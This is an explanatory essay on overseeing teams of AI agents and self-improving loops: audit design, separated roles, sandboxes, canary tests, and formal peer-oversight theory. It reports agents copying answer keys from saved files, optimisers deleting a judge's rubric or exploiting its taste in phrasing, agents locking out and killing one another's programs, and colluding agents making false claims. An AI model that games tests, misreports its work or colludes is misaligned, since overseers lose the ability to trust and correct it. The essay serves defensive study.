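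In the basic version, a mechanical system measures performance. Ray then replaces it with a supervising agent, which measures the workers' performance more accurately when it puts in more effort. The supervisor is also self-interested, so the designer has to reward it for monitoring and the workers for their output.

Ray proves that when the designer can choose both the size of the team and the rewards, the best team size depends on conditions such as uncertainty and the cost of effort, but the best rewards do not. This remains true with a supervising agent. When conditions change, the designer should therefore change the size of the team and leave the rewards alone.

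A simple case, which adds a few assumptions to Ray's cost function, shows how this can happen. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 1 to the designer, who pays b for each unit measured. An agent works harder until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, so it chooses e = b/c. Measurement errors make its pay uncertain, and the designer has to compensate it for that risk, at a rate r. Suppose also that the typical error is σn, so that it grows with the size of the team. The total value of the team is then

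V = n × [b/c − b²/(2c) − ½rσ²n²b²]

The terms in brackets are an agent's output, the cost of its effort and the compensation for risk. If c = 1, r = 1 and σ = 0.1, the best choice is ten agents with b = 0.5, for a value of 2.5. If the errors double, to σ = 0.2, the best choice is five agents, still with b = 0.5, for a value of 1.25. Keeping all ten would mean cutting b to 0.2, for a value of 1.

Ray also finds it efficient to match the best supervisors with the best workers, although an owner might prefer to put the best supervisor over the weakest workers, who make the most mistakes. However, Ray's model leaves out shared blind spots, and the best supervisor and the best workers may well run on the same AI model.

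Language models are not paid wages. Ray's agents are more like those in reinforcement learning, which adjust their behaviour to earn more reward, so the model applies best to training. An agent that earns reward only for finishing its own module has no reason to check the rest. For agents already in use, instructions may matter more, since the safety lead in the sepsis experiment did its job without reward.

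### A thousand agents and a proof checker

Neglect does less damage when a deterministic check covers the finished work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete Lean proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of agents wrote the Lean proof in 11 days, directed by a researcher and using a platform designed for such work.

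Two months later, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 reproduced the result in 28.7 hours (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). They had only general-purpose tools and no researcher to steer them, but Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions and 47 results from the earlier proof.

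One agent led and the other 999 helped. The lead divided the problem and assigned the parts, and helpers asked it about unclear tasks. Each agent worked on its own branch of the code and submitted proofs to a shared main branch, where a grader checked them. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. Anthropic had learned the value of such records from its first attempts at the September proof, which failed when agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

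If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, even if the agents didn't check one another. Diffusion of responsibility could waste the team's time, as when a helper skips a step and Lean rejects the proof, but it could not put a false step into an accepted proof. The sepsis teams had no such protection, because eight modules could each work and still form a program that sent sick patients home. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so people still have to read the statements and definitions.

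Lean also doesn't check how the agents behave while they work. An agent could write a valid proof and still delete another agent's files, use up a shared resource or access a system without permission. Shared resources were a problem even without misconduct. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on a single machine, it had to stop or restart more than half the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

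Separate safety measures covered the agents' behaviour. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access, connected only to a gateway to the model, the code and the database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed all the team's actions offline. None of these measures relied on the helpers to report one another. Unlike Lean, though, a classifier or monitor can be wrong about what it checks, and Martin says no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents.

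### Will better models solve this?

Some evidence supports the view that all this is a fault in the prompts, which better models may make harmless. A prompt creates the safety lead, and some newer models do much better in groups. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents had to convert the same program into three different languages, and none knew at first about the others. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly fought until one locked the others out, or never resolved the conflict. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

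The sepsis results suggest the opposite, since the most capable model had by far the largest gap. But that model had the smallest gap on the recommender, so Srinivasan and colleagues see no clear trend with capability. A company cannot safely infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on another task. All five were Claude models older than Fable 5.2, so the newest models may do better. An owner can check by giving the same job to one agent and to a team, then counting how often any agent tests the finished product.

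More capable models may also keep this fault because it comes partly from behaviour developers want. A coder that stays within its module is following instructions, and an agent that rewrites whatever it dislikes can do serious damage. In the three-language experiment, agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts to kill one another's programs. Training can also make agents more deferential. Anderson reports that OpenAI partly blames its agents' deference to their peers on training them to work under an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks. Developers want agents to intervene only when a colleague's work is dangerous, which takes judgement as well as obedience.

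Even if a better prompt solved the problem, somebody would have to keep it in place. In the three-loop company, a safety lead that finds more faults will probably lower the pass rate, so the update loop may well delete the sentence in the prompt that creates the safety lead role.

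## What a self-improving loop must not be able to change

A loop that keeps whatever raises its score may delete much more than one safety instruction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports an extreme case. One language model, the judge, rated codebases from 1 to 5. A second model, the optimiser, rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of expert reviewers, and an automatic gate kept whichever version had the smallest average error. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge returned prose with no ratings in it, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 for every missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the gate kept the instructions that had no rubric, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

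A judge that gives every codebase a 3 can easily do better on this measure than an informative judge. Suppose experts give three codebases 2, 3 and 4. A judge that gives them 4, 4 and 5 is off by 1.33 points on average, but it ranks the best codebase first. Giving all three a 3 cuts the average error to 0.67 without distinguishing better codebases from worse ones.

### How selection finds the flaws in a score

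Each component in that loop worked as designed. The loop could propose, evaluate and apply changes without outside approval, so which changes survived depended only on the score.

A candidate's score is its true quality plus some error, so a loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate tends to pick one whose error raised its score. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate that if no proposal is better than the original and the errors are random and independent, the loop still accepts about four of 99 proposals, because a lucky score occasionally beats the previous best. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the reported score rises by about 5 points while true quality stays the same.

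Testing the winner on new cases would expose that kind of luck. A consistent error is harder to remove, and Wahi describes two loops in which the optimiser changed the agent to fit one. In the first, a data-loading fault labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, the judge marked this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. In the second, the optimiser found that a judge favoured certain stock phrases and made the agent put them in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

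Wahi first tried giving the judge better instructions. Over four rounds of tighter definitions and caps on the scores for known defects, exact agreement with the reference ratings fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 51.9%. The gain is only five more matches among 54 codebases, but it fits Wahi's explanation that a model can disregard a rubric's advice but not the order in which it has to write.

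### Four roles with separate powers

PROCTOR, the system that Wahi built in response, improves an agent's instructions by dividing the work among four AI roles. Suppose the agent reviews contracts and keeps missing terms that run too long. The Orchestrator runs the agent on a set of test contracts and collects the failures. It is the only role with tools and lasting memory, so only it can run tests, read and write files, or change the agent's instructions. It sends the failed cases to the Critic, which diagnoses the cause but may not suggest new wording for the instructions. A model that did both jobs might invent a diagnosis to justify an edit it had already chosen.

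The Optimizer turns the diagnosis into a patch, a small set of edits to the instructions. It cannot run tests or apply its own patch. The Teacher then grades the patch on criteria such as whether the new rule would hold for contracts outside the test set and whether the agent could carry it out. The Teacher can reject a patch but cannot write one. The Critic, the Optimizer and the Teacher have no tools, receive only what the Orchestrator sends them, and start fresh each round.

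Two conditions decide what happens to a patch:

Apply p only if M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

Keep p only if R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S)

Here S is the current set of instructions, p the patch, and S ⊕ p the patched instructions. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, and T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it. R is the share of training cases that the agent passes when the Orchestrator runs it. If R falls, the Critic diagnoses the newly failed cases and the Optimizer attempts a repair. After three failed attempts, the Orchestrator restores the last good version.

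A patch fails the mechanical checks if it adds more than one worked example, makes more than two edits, includes instructions for the agent to read files or run commands, or changes the agent's required answer format. The limit on edits rises to five when the Critic has called for a larger restructuring. The format check should prevent a repeat of the deleted rubric.

A patch that fails any of these checks is rejected even if the Teacher approves it. The Teacher is an AI judge with the usual weaknesses, and it reads text that another model wrote to win its approval. A program that counts edits gives the same result however persuasive the patch is. But a count of edits cannot show whether a rule is sensible, so the Teacher can still block a patch that passes every check. The Teacher cannot substitute its own version, which would be a stronger power and would require stronger evidence.

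Running the mechanical checks first also saves money. In one run on a hundred cases, testing the agent used about 45 million tokens (the units of text that models process), while the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000.

The Orchestrator is the weak point in this division of powers because it both runs the checks and applies the patches. Wahi considers this concentration useful because every consequential action passes through one place where somebody can inspect it. But the Orchestrator is also an agent, so an owner who copies the design should enforce the acceptance rule in ordinary code rather than rely on the Orchestrator to follow instructions.

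### Five layers and a test that nobody should pass

The separated roles and the mechanical checks are two of PROCTOR's five layers of protection. Wahi orders the layers from the agent outwards:

1. A sandbox removes the tools and stored files that would let an agent look up the answers.
2. The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher work without tools or memory of earlier rounds, on information that the Orchestrator selects.
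3. The mechanical checks reject malformed patches, whatever the Teacher thinks of them.
4. A held-out test uses cases that the Orchestrator sets aside once, at the start. The other roles never see these cases, and the Orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate.
5. Canary cases, which no honest agent can pass, reveal when an agent has seen the answers.

The fifth layer came from an accident in early runs without a sandbox. Agents searched their working folder, found saved results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string." The agents passed all 47 cases in a set of commercial contracts, but the same set-up passed 32 (68.1%) after the files and tools were removed. On five other sets, the agents also scored 100%, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% in clean runs.

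One of the 47 cases had a mistake in its answer key, which required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation. No reading of the contract leads to that answer, so an agent that gave it must have seen the key. Wahi now deliberately plants such cases as canaries, and a perfect score triggers an audit instead of a promotion. Unlike a list of forbidden actions, canaries can expose cheating without anyone having to predict how the agent will cheat. They fail if the agent recognises them and avoids the key's answer on purpose.

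Canaries are tests that an agent should fail, unlike the planted bugs an owner might use to test a reviewer, which the reviewer should catch.

The held-out test provides limited evidence because most of the test sets are small. On the largest set, a round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence that the gain was general, but the held-out gain was only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged set often moved the result by one case. Sets with fewer than twenty cases had no held-out test.

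### What got past the guardrails

Wahi counts thirteen times that the automatic gates rejected or reversed a change over about fifty rounds of improvement. Six of these changes had passed the mechanical checks and been approved by the Teacher, but then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests caught them, which is a good reason to measure a change after applying it. The total of thirteen is slightly too high, because it includes the deleted rubric, which the paper elsewhere says was caught only by a human audit.

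The design still has weaknesses. When the Teacher rejects a patch, the Optimizer may revise it up to three times and keeps the earlier objections in memory, so a patch that passes on the third attempt may be better or may just suit this Teacher. The check for forbidden tool use looks for known phrases, so it misses new ones. The Optimizer's written guidance also allowed four edits and three examples, more than the mechanical checks accept, and at least two rejected patches seem to have failed because the Optimizer followed this guidance.

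A larger gap concerns R, the pass rate that decides whether a patch stays. For the contract tasks with free-form answers, an AI judge determines whether each case passes. A patch that exploits the judge's taste in phrasing could therefore pass the mechanical checks, satisfy the Teacher and raise R. The held-out test would not expose it either, because the same judge scores those cases. Chen, Zhu and Zheng express the problem as

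expected audited gain − expected true gain = λ × expected rise in the judge's bias

where λ measures how much of the judge's bias the auditor shares. If optimisation has added 10 points of bias and the auditor shares half of it, the audit overstates the gain by 5 points. New test cases do not lower λ. A grader with different errors does, such as a program that checks the claimed property directly.

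PROCTOR is a field report from one developer's work, mostly on legal and commercial documents. The test sets had between 9 and 100 cases, each pass rate came from a single run, and every agent and judge belonged to one model family. Wahi had no matched loop without guardrails for comparison, so the report shows that these failures happen in practice but not how many of them the design prevents.

### A sealed audit under controlled conditions

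In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could rewrite both its program and the tests used to judge it. The researchers also scored every program on a hidden version of the game with slightly different dynamics, which provided a comparison that a field report lacks.

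In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on tests the model had written, yet 15 of the programs played worse than random moves. Programs from six of the seven models lost at Pong by the maximum margin despite scoring at least 0.83 on the models' own tests. A model could produce this gap without cheating, by writing easy tests or tests that rested on the same mistaken idea as its program.

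The remedy, called SEAL, lets the model keep its own tests, but those tests no longer decide which changes are kept. A separate program runs the current and proposed versions on hidden instances of the game. If the proposed version is clearly worse, the program rejects it and restores the current one. It tells the model only whether the change was accepted. On Breakout, all six models in this test finished with better programs than they did without protection, with Gemini-3-Flash scoring 30.0 instead of 7.9. Rules that only constrained the model's own tests, such as a ban on weakening them, left four of the six models worse off than having no rule.

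Keeping the audit's numerical scores secret mattered as well. Five of the six models did worse when the audit also revealed them, and the other did equally well. One model's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7, but the size of that drop is uncertain because there were only three runs each and their results varied widely.

Part of SEAL's benefit came from being able to restore the old version. When Guo and colleagues gave four models the same number of proposals under each arrangement, the average final score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. The average was 13.9 with a gate that relied on the model's own tests but restored the old version after a failure. An owner who can't yet build a sealed audit should at least save every version.

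Neither kind of gate can be perfect. Let α be the chance that a gate rejects a good change and β the chance that it accepts a bad one. Guo and colleagues show that for a gate that uses only what the loop can see,

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the evidence differs between good and bad changes. If TV is 0.2, the rates of accepting bad changes and rejecting good ones must add up to at least 0.8. An outside audit helps only if it adds evidence that better distinguishes good changes from bad ones, and it can still rank versions in the wrong order. In one run, a new version's score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 on the sealed audit but fell from 17.6 to 13.8 on the hidden evaluation.

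*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if programs can be complex enough to refer to themselves, even an outside checking program cannot both approve every real improvement and reject every false one. The owner has to choose which error to tolerate, and rejecting some good changes usually does less harm than approving false improvements.

Held-out tests also become less reliable with repeated use. Each accept or reject decision gives the loop a little information about the tests, so after many rounds the surviving changes may suit those particular tests. As a precaution, *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) keeps a second held-out set for the final evaluation. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) presents REUSE, a stricter rule for accepting changes. It lets a loop reuse one test set while limiting the chance of accepting even one false improvement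 in the whole run. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that in their live experiments, existing methods accepted up to 20.7% false improvements and REUSE accepted none.

### Why an audit expires

Suppose the owner of the three-loop company audits the build loop on Monday, and the update loop rewrites the build loop's instructions every night. By Friday the instructions have changed four times, so the audit accurately describes a version that is no longer in use.

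*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes five laws of recursive self-improvement, one of which is that any step that changes what a system does invalidates every earlier description of it. The paper's system, MetaRSI, alternates between producing training data, editing the harness and retraining the model. In one example, an agent keeps declaring tasks finished without running a check. MetaRSI first produces training examples of running the check, then adds reminders to the harness, which largely fix the problem. Because the training examples were made for the agent as it was before the reminders, MetaRSI must collect new evidence before it retrains the model.

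The rule is sensible as a default, but "invalidates" is too strong. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, measured how much an accepted change to an agent's instructions altered its behaviour on 50 airline customer-service tasks. The change altered the outcome of 17% of tasks, beyond the variation they saw when nothing had changed. Most of what an owner knew about the old version would still hold for the new one, but the owner wouldn't know which part. Some tasks went from failure to success and others from success to failure, so a steady overall score could hide the new failures. And if each nightly rewrite altered a random 17% of outcomes, fewer than half would remain untouched after four nights.

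Tan and colleagues say that a loop that kept improving while relying on outdated descriptions would refute their law, but their main experiments don't vary the age of the evidence. MetaRSI also makes an exception to the law by allowing several harness edits in a row on the same evidence, even though it classes harness edits as steps that change behaviour. The law is better read as a warning that, after a change, anyone who relies on the old audit should show that it still applies.

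Changing the verifier does more damage, because it affects every earlier score. Tan and colleagues derive this from their law, and the argument is much stronger here. If the company's pass rate rises from 70% to 85% after the update loop has rewritten both sets of instructions, the two figures come from different standards. To separate the causes, the owner can run the saved old build instructions on the same requests and have the new review loop judge the results. If 82% pass, 12 of the 15 points came from the new standard and only 3 from better code. The calculation still doesn't show which standard is right. For that, the owner needs a fixed reference, such as a set of changes whose bugs people have already confirmed.

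Another of the five laws holds that trust in a loop depends on what the loop cannot change. If it can edit the test, a higher score could come from either a better system or an easier test. The deleted rubric and the Atari experiment both support this. But Tan and colleagues also treat any gain on a test the loop cannot change as a gain in capability, which the evidence contradicts. The agents that scored 100% on the contracts did so by reading the answers, without ever altering the test. The loop therefore has to be unable to read the evaluator as well as unable to change it, as in the robot scheme of Zhou and colleagues.

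### How often researchers check

Many published claims of self-improvement lack some of this evidence. Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched a preprint server for papers up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract mentioned recursive self-improvement. Of 173 papers, 114 reported an experiment on a self-improving loop that their authors had built, and 90 of those called their own system recursively self-improving.

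For each study, the reviewers recorded 30 items and noted the supporting passages. The items covered what the study claimed, what the loop changed, which signal guided it, who or what graded the result, and whether the test tasks played any part in selecting changes. The scheme separates claims about the final system, which a good final score can support, from claims about the process. Showing that gains build up requires audits along the way, and showing that the loop works reliably requires several complete runs. The table shows what the 90 studies reported.

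| Evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some testing beyond the tasks used in development | 81 (90%) |
| Testing on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 (60%) |
| Audits across rounds or at checkpoints | 39 (43%) |
| Comparison with another method on the same budget | 33 (37%) |
| Audits of two or more complete reruns | 20 (22%) |

Another 66 studies reported a single run of the loop or did not say how many runs they made. In 14 studies the system could change its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those mentioned no fixed outside reference. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 ran the old and new procedures from the same starting point on the same budget. In MetaRSI, one of the four, the revised procedure added 7.2 points to the starting system and the original added 4.9.

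The figures for separate testing are probably too high. An AI assistant coded the studies first, and a person then coded a random 30 without seeing its answers. A third reader settled their 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174. The sample is small, but the assistant's errors tended to overstate how many independent tests the studies had. Among the 22 self-described recursive systems in the sample, 45% used tasks that had played no part in selection and 14% audited reruns. Some researchers may have run checks they didn't report, and the search missed work that uses other names for the same idea.

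Missing audits matter because researchers who do check often find that the results disagree. In 24 of the 114 studies, gains made during development carried over only partly, or not at all, to an outside test. One robot loop accepted a change only after it had passed replays, fresh trials and a held-out task, yet in 123 rounds the robot never completed the job it was meant to learn. The test counted the arm as having reached its target once it touched an imaginary sphere around the target, and the agent learned to stop the arm exactly on the sphere's surface.

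### What the update loop may write

The owner of the three-loop company should first take away the update loop's power to rewrite the review loop's instructions. The update loop could still propose changes, but only the owner could apply them.

A file's role is a better guide than its name to whether it needs this protection. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a prompt or memory rule as part of the updating mechanism whenever it governs later improvements. A line in the company's shared notes telling agents to ignore a failing test would count if the review loop reads those notes. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) is stricter, letting the loop change only a small steering component and a versioned harness around a frozen model.

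For the changes that remain, Wang and Qi propose that a change go live without human approval only if the platform has saved the old version and somebody has measured how well the verifier works. They measure a verifier's strength by the correlation between its verdicts and those of a trusted reference. Accuracy can mislead because, if 90% of changes are good, a verifier that passes everything is right 90% of the time but has a strength of zero.

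Wang and Qi found a faulty AI gate on their own platform. It was supposed to give lower scores to training sets dominated by a few examples, but it gave 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the set was. Nobody had noticed, because the gate always returned a number and never an error. Their low-effort test for this fault is to remove the property that a verifier is supposed to measure and see whether the score changes. The owner could test the review loop in the same way, by submitting the same change with and without a serious bug.

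Saving the old version matters because an agent can't reliably undo a change by generating a new edit. In the airline experiment, restoring a saved prompt returned the agent to its original behaviour, while three attempts to generate an undo did not. Wang and Qi therefore allow unattended edits to prompts, tools and skills but require human approval for changes to model weights. They tested this rule only on prompts, and their data don't show how strong a verifier has to be.

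Applied to the company, these findings suggest the following division.

| Change | Who may make it | New audit before use |
|---|---|---|
| Build loop's instructions | Update loop, with the old version saved | Old and new versions on the held-out tests |
| Review loop's instructions | Owner, who may consider the update loop's proposal | Planted bugs, plus a fresh score for saved build versions |
| Update loop's instructions or acceptance rule | Owner | Successors that the old and new update loops produce from the same start |
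| The AI model behind any loop | Owner | The full audit for that loop |
| Held-out tests and canaries | Owner, and no loop may read them | A new baseline for every loop |

The fourth row applies even if nobody at the company has changed anything, because a provider may replace the model behind a service. The update loop reads the other loops' transcripts, so the held-out tests in the last row have to run where they leave no transcripts it can read. The loop should receive only a pass or fail result for its change.

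An audit also has to cover the version that runs. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that an agent may not alter a skill (a stored set of instructions) after loading it. An approved edit creates a new skill, which needs its own verification before the next session, and the log records a digital fingerprint of the text before and after the edit. If loops followed the same rules, their owner could match each audit to an exact set of instructions and see at once which loops were running on an expired audit.

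Each update needs a run of the held-out tests, so updating nightly takes a lot of testing. Weekly updates would need fewer runs and keep each audit valid for longer, but the owner would find it harder to tell which of the week's edits had caused a problem. Neither schedule undoes the harm a bad version does while it is in use.

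## How many agents must be able to prevent each harm

A company can't undo every harm, so somebody has to be able to stop a bad version before customers use it. Having two loops and an owner take part in a release doesn't guarantee that any of them can. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, define a property that an owner can use to check whether somebody can. A process has peer k-oversight if, whenever it ends in harm, at least k different agents could each have guaranteed a safe outcome at some point.

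### What counts as being able to prevent harm

The definition starts from a decision mechanism, which maps every point where an agent makes a choice, the options there and the outcomes they lead to. Some outcomes are harmful. Agents act one at a time, and at most one agent controls each point. A strategy is an agent's plan for what to choose at every point it controls. A strategy avoids harm from a given point if following it from there prevents every harmful outcome, whatever the other agents do.

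An agent is counterfactually responsible for a harm if, at some point on the path to that harm, it had a strategy to prevent it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed the principle behind this idea, that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Under this definition, responsibility depends only on what an agent was able to do, so an agent can be responsible without having meant any harm.

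In symbols, a mechanism is

M = (V, E, Q, H, A, {Cₐ})

where V is the set of points, E the possible steps between them, Q the starting points, H the harmful outcomes, A the agents, and Cₐ the points that agent a controls. A strategy s gives a next point s(u) for each u in Cₐ. It avoids harm from u if every path u₁, …, uₙ from u₁ = u to a harmful outcome uₙ has some i < n with

uᵢ ∈ Cₐ and uᵢ₊₁ ≠ s(uᵢ)

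In other words, harm can occur only if agent a departs from its own plan. If R(p) is the number of agents responsible along a path p, then

M ensures k-oversight if R(p) ≥ k for every path p from Q to H

A single weak path is enough to lower k for the whole process.

### Three factories and a responsibility gap

Suppose three factories must each dump one load of pollutant into one of three lakes. Factory 1 can use lake A or B, factory 2 can use B or C, and factory 3 can use A or C. Two loads in the same lake kill its fish. The factories choose in order, and each knows the earlier choices. Harm means that fish die in any lake.

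| Factory 1 | Factory 2 | Factory 3 | Fish | Who could have guaranteed their survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | Die | Factory 3 |
| A | B | C | Survive | |
| A | C | A or C | Die | Nobody |
| B | B | A or C | Die | Nobody |
| B | C | A | Survive | |
| B | C | C | Die | Factory 3 |

Six of the eight possible sequences kill fish. In four of those six, no factory could have guaranteed a safe outcome, and these four form the responsibility gap.

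When factory 2 follows A with C, fish are certain to die. If it had chosen B, the decision would have passed to factory 3, which might still have chosen A. Mohsen and Naumov treat making harm unavoidable as a separate kind of responsibility. At most one agent can take the step that removes the last safe outcome, so this kind of responsibility alone can never give two-oversight.

Giving factories 2 and 3 to one company closes the gap, because that company can always send the last two loads to the two unused lakes. Giving it factories 1 and 2 instead does not, because factory 3 can still choose a lake that already has a load.

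The property is related to separation of duty, which *A Framework for Managing Separation of Duty Policies* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes as a fundamental principle of information security. For example, a firm might forbid the employee who enters a payment from approving it. But dividing the steps doesn't by itself give anyone the power to prevent harm. The three factories had a different controller for every step and still left a gap, which closed when one company took over two of them.

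### Six factories and two agents

Now suppose there are six factories, with factories 4, 5 and 6 connected to the same pairs of lakes as factories 1, 2 and 3. Four factories can reach each lake, and its fish die only if all four use it. A single AI agent that directs every factory can spread the loads evenly, so this arrangement has one-oversight. If that agent fails, nobody else can prevent the harm.

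Mohsen and Naumov then divide control among three agents. One directs factories 1 and 4, another 2 and 5, and the last 3 and 6. If the first three loads go to different lakes, no lake can end up with more than three loads, so the fish are safe. Otherwise one lake has two loads, and only two of the remaining factories can reach it. Different agents direct those two factories, and either agent can save the fish by sending its load elsewhere, so the arrangement has two-oversight.

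Two agents can achieve the same level if one directs factories 1 to 3 and the other directs factories 4 to 6. Either agent can put one load in each lake. The other agent can then add at most two loads to any lake, which isn't enough to kill the fish.

The two-agent version also has the practical advantage that each agent can guarantee safety without knowing what the other has done. In the three-agent version, an agent has to know which lake already has two loads.

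### Why k agents are enough

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control gives a process k-oversight, then some division among just k agents does too. A company may want more than k agents for other reasons, such as speed, but it does not need them for k-oversight.

The proof gives each point in the process a number. Harmful outcomes get 0 and safe outcomes get infinity. If the process never returns to an earlier point, the algorithm can work backwards from the outcomes with the rule

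N(u) = min(highest N among the next points, lowest N among the next points + 1)

No division of control can guarantee more responsible agents from a point than that point's number. Moving back one step can add at most one responsible agent, because only the agent choosing at that step can gain a new way to avoid harm. There is also always an option that preserves every agent's existing ability to avoid harm. These two facts give the rule's two limits.

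To reach k-oversight, an owner assigns every point numbered 1 to agent 1, every point numbered 2 to agent 2, and so on up to k. The number can fall by at most one at each step, so if a process starts at k or higher and ends in harm, its number must fall from k to k − 1, and so on down to 0. A different agent controls each of these falls. Each agent always has an option that does not lower the number, so any one of them can prevent the harm by taking it.

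In the three-factory example the starting point gets a 1, so no division of control could produce two-oversight. In the six-factory example it gets a 3, so three-oversight is possible, one level higher than in either arrangement above. One agent would direct the early loads while they could still be spread evenly. Once a lake was due to get two of the first three loads, another agent would decide on any third load for that lake, and a third agent on any fourth. Which agent directs a factory would then depend on what had already happened.

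The algorithm decides whether any division of control gives k-oversight and, if so, constructs one. It runs in polynomial time, so the work grows moderately with the size of the map, but the map can be enormous. Twenty yes-or-no decisions can lead to 1,048,576 outcomes. Jiang and Naumov (2025) show in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that when a process is described by a compact formula instead of a full map, even checking a fixed order of decisions for a gap belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient solution. The algorithm is therefore better suited to a release process with a few decisions than to everything a loop does in a day.

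### Releasing a change at the three-loop company

Suppose the build loop has written a change that would delete customer records. It can submit the change or withdraw it. If it submits, the review loop can pass or block the change, and if the change passes, the owner can ship or hold it. The records are lost only if the build loop submits the change, the review loop passes it and the owner ships it. Each of the three parties can prevent the loss, so the process has three-oversight.

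This depends on every release following the same path. If urgent fixes can skip the owner, only the build and review loops can stop a harmful one, and the whole process drops to two-oversight. The level also drops to two if the update loop can dictate what the build and review loops decide by rewriting their instructions, because only the update loop and the owner would then be able to prevent the harm.

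How the parties combine their decisions matters as much as who takes part. If the build loop, the review loop and the owner vote at the same time and a majority decides, all three may vote to ship the harmful change. None of them could have prevented this alone, because the other two votes would still have been a majority, so the company would have no oversight in this sense.

Decisions made in parallel can also cause harm together, even when each one looks reasonable. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that agents proved safe individually can still behave unsafely as a group. They cite an experiment in which combinations of models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for the models alone.

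At the three-loop company, two agents in the build loop might be moving billing from an old service to a new one. One agent decides whether the old service stops charging customers, and the other decides whether the new service starts. Customers pay twice if both services charge, and the company collects nothing if neither does. When the agents choose at the same time, neither can guarantee alone that exactly one service charges.

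*Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) describes the same problem with two self-driving cars that collide if both slow down or both keep their speed. The gap closes if one car chooses first and tells the other. If the agents in the billing example did the same, the one that chose second could always avoid the harm. That would give one-oversight, and adding a reviewer who can hold the combined release would raise it to two-oversight.

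Parallel decisions don't always leave a gap. If harm requires both agents to go ahead, either can prevent it by holding back.

### When some of the agents collude

Mohsen and Naumov say that (k+1)-oversight protects against k colluding agents. If at least three agents could each have prevented any given harm, and two agents colluded, at least one honest agent had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the colluders did. If every honest agent follows such a strategy whenever it has one, the harm cannot occur. The logic is sound, but it assumes a lot about the remaining honest agent.

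That agent has to know where it is in the process. Naumov gives the example of two election candidates who draw straws to settle a tie. The one who draws could win by pulling the long straw but can't tell which straw is long. Naumov therefore counts an agent as responsible only if it knows which action would prevent the outcome.

The remaining agent also has to recognise harm. The review loop could satisfy the formal definition by blocking every change, without recognising any harm, but a company can't work that way. A useful loop has to tell harmful changes from good ones, while in the definition the list of harmful outcomes is given in advance. Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can predict in every case whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a known dangerous one. A reviewer can still recognise many dangerous changes, but not with the certainty that the map assumes.

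Colluding agents may also mislead the honest one. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave two members of a cooperative team a private channel and tested 19 models. Without being told to collude, the pair gained an advantage over the rest of the team with 11 of the models. Chance alone could produce an advantage with about half the models, so this is weak evidence of unprompted collusion. When the pair was told to maximise its own reward, the number rose to 15.

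In further tests, colluding agents did best when they made false claims that the others couldn't easily verify. Auditing the private channel and checking claims against shared records both reduced collusion. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of departments. Some agents have much more influence than others, but oversight counts them all equally.

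Even when nobody colludes, an agent that could prevent a harm may not have enough time to do it. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. In Naumov's simplified model, the human driver could brake or leave the car to the autopilot. The autopilot could then brake or hand control back, in which case the driver had a last chance to brake. Both could have prevented the death, so the car had two-oversight in the model. However, the car was designed to return control only a few seconds before a collision, and the model leaves out how long an agent has to act. The company would have the same problem if its software shipped any change that the owner had not answered within an hour, because the owner might be asleep.

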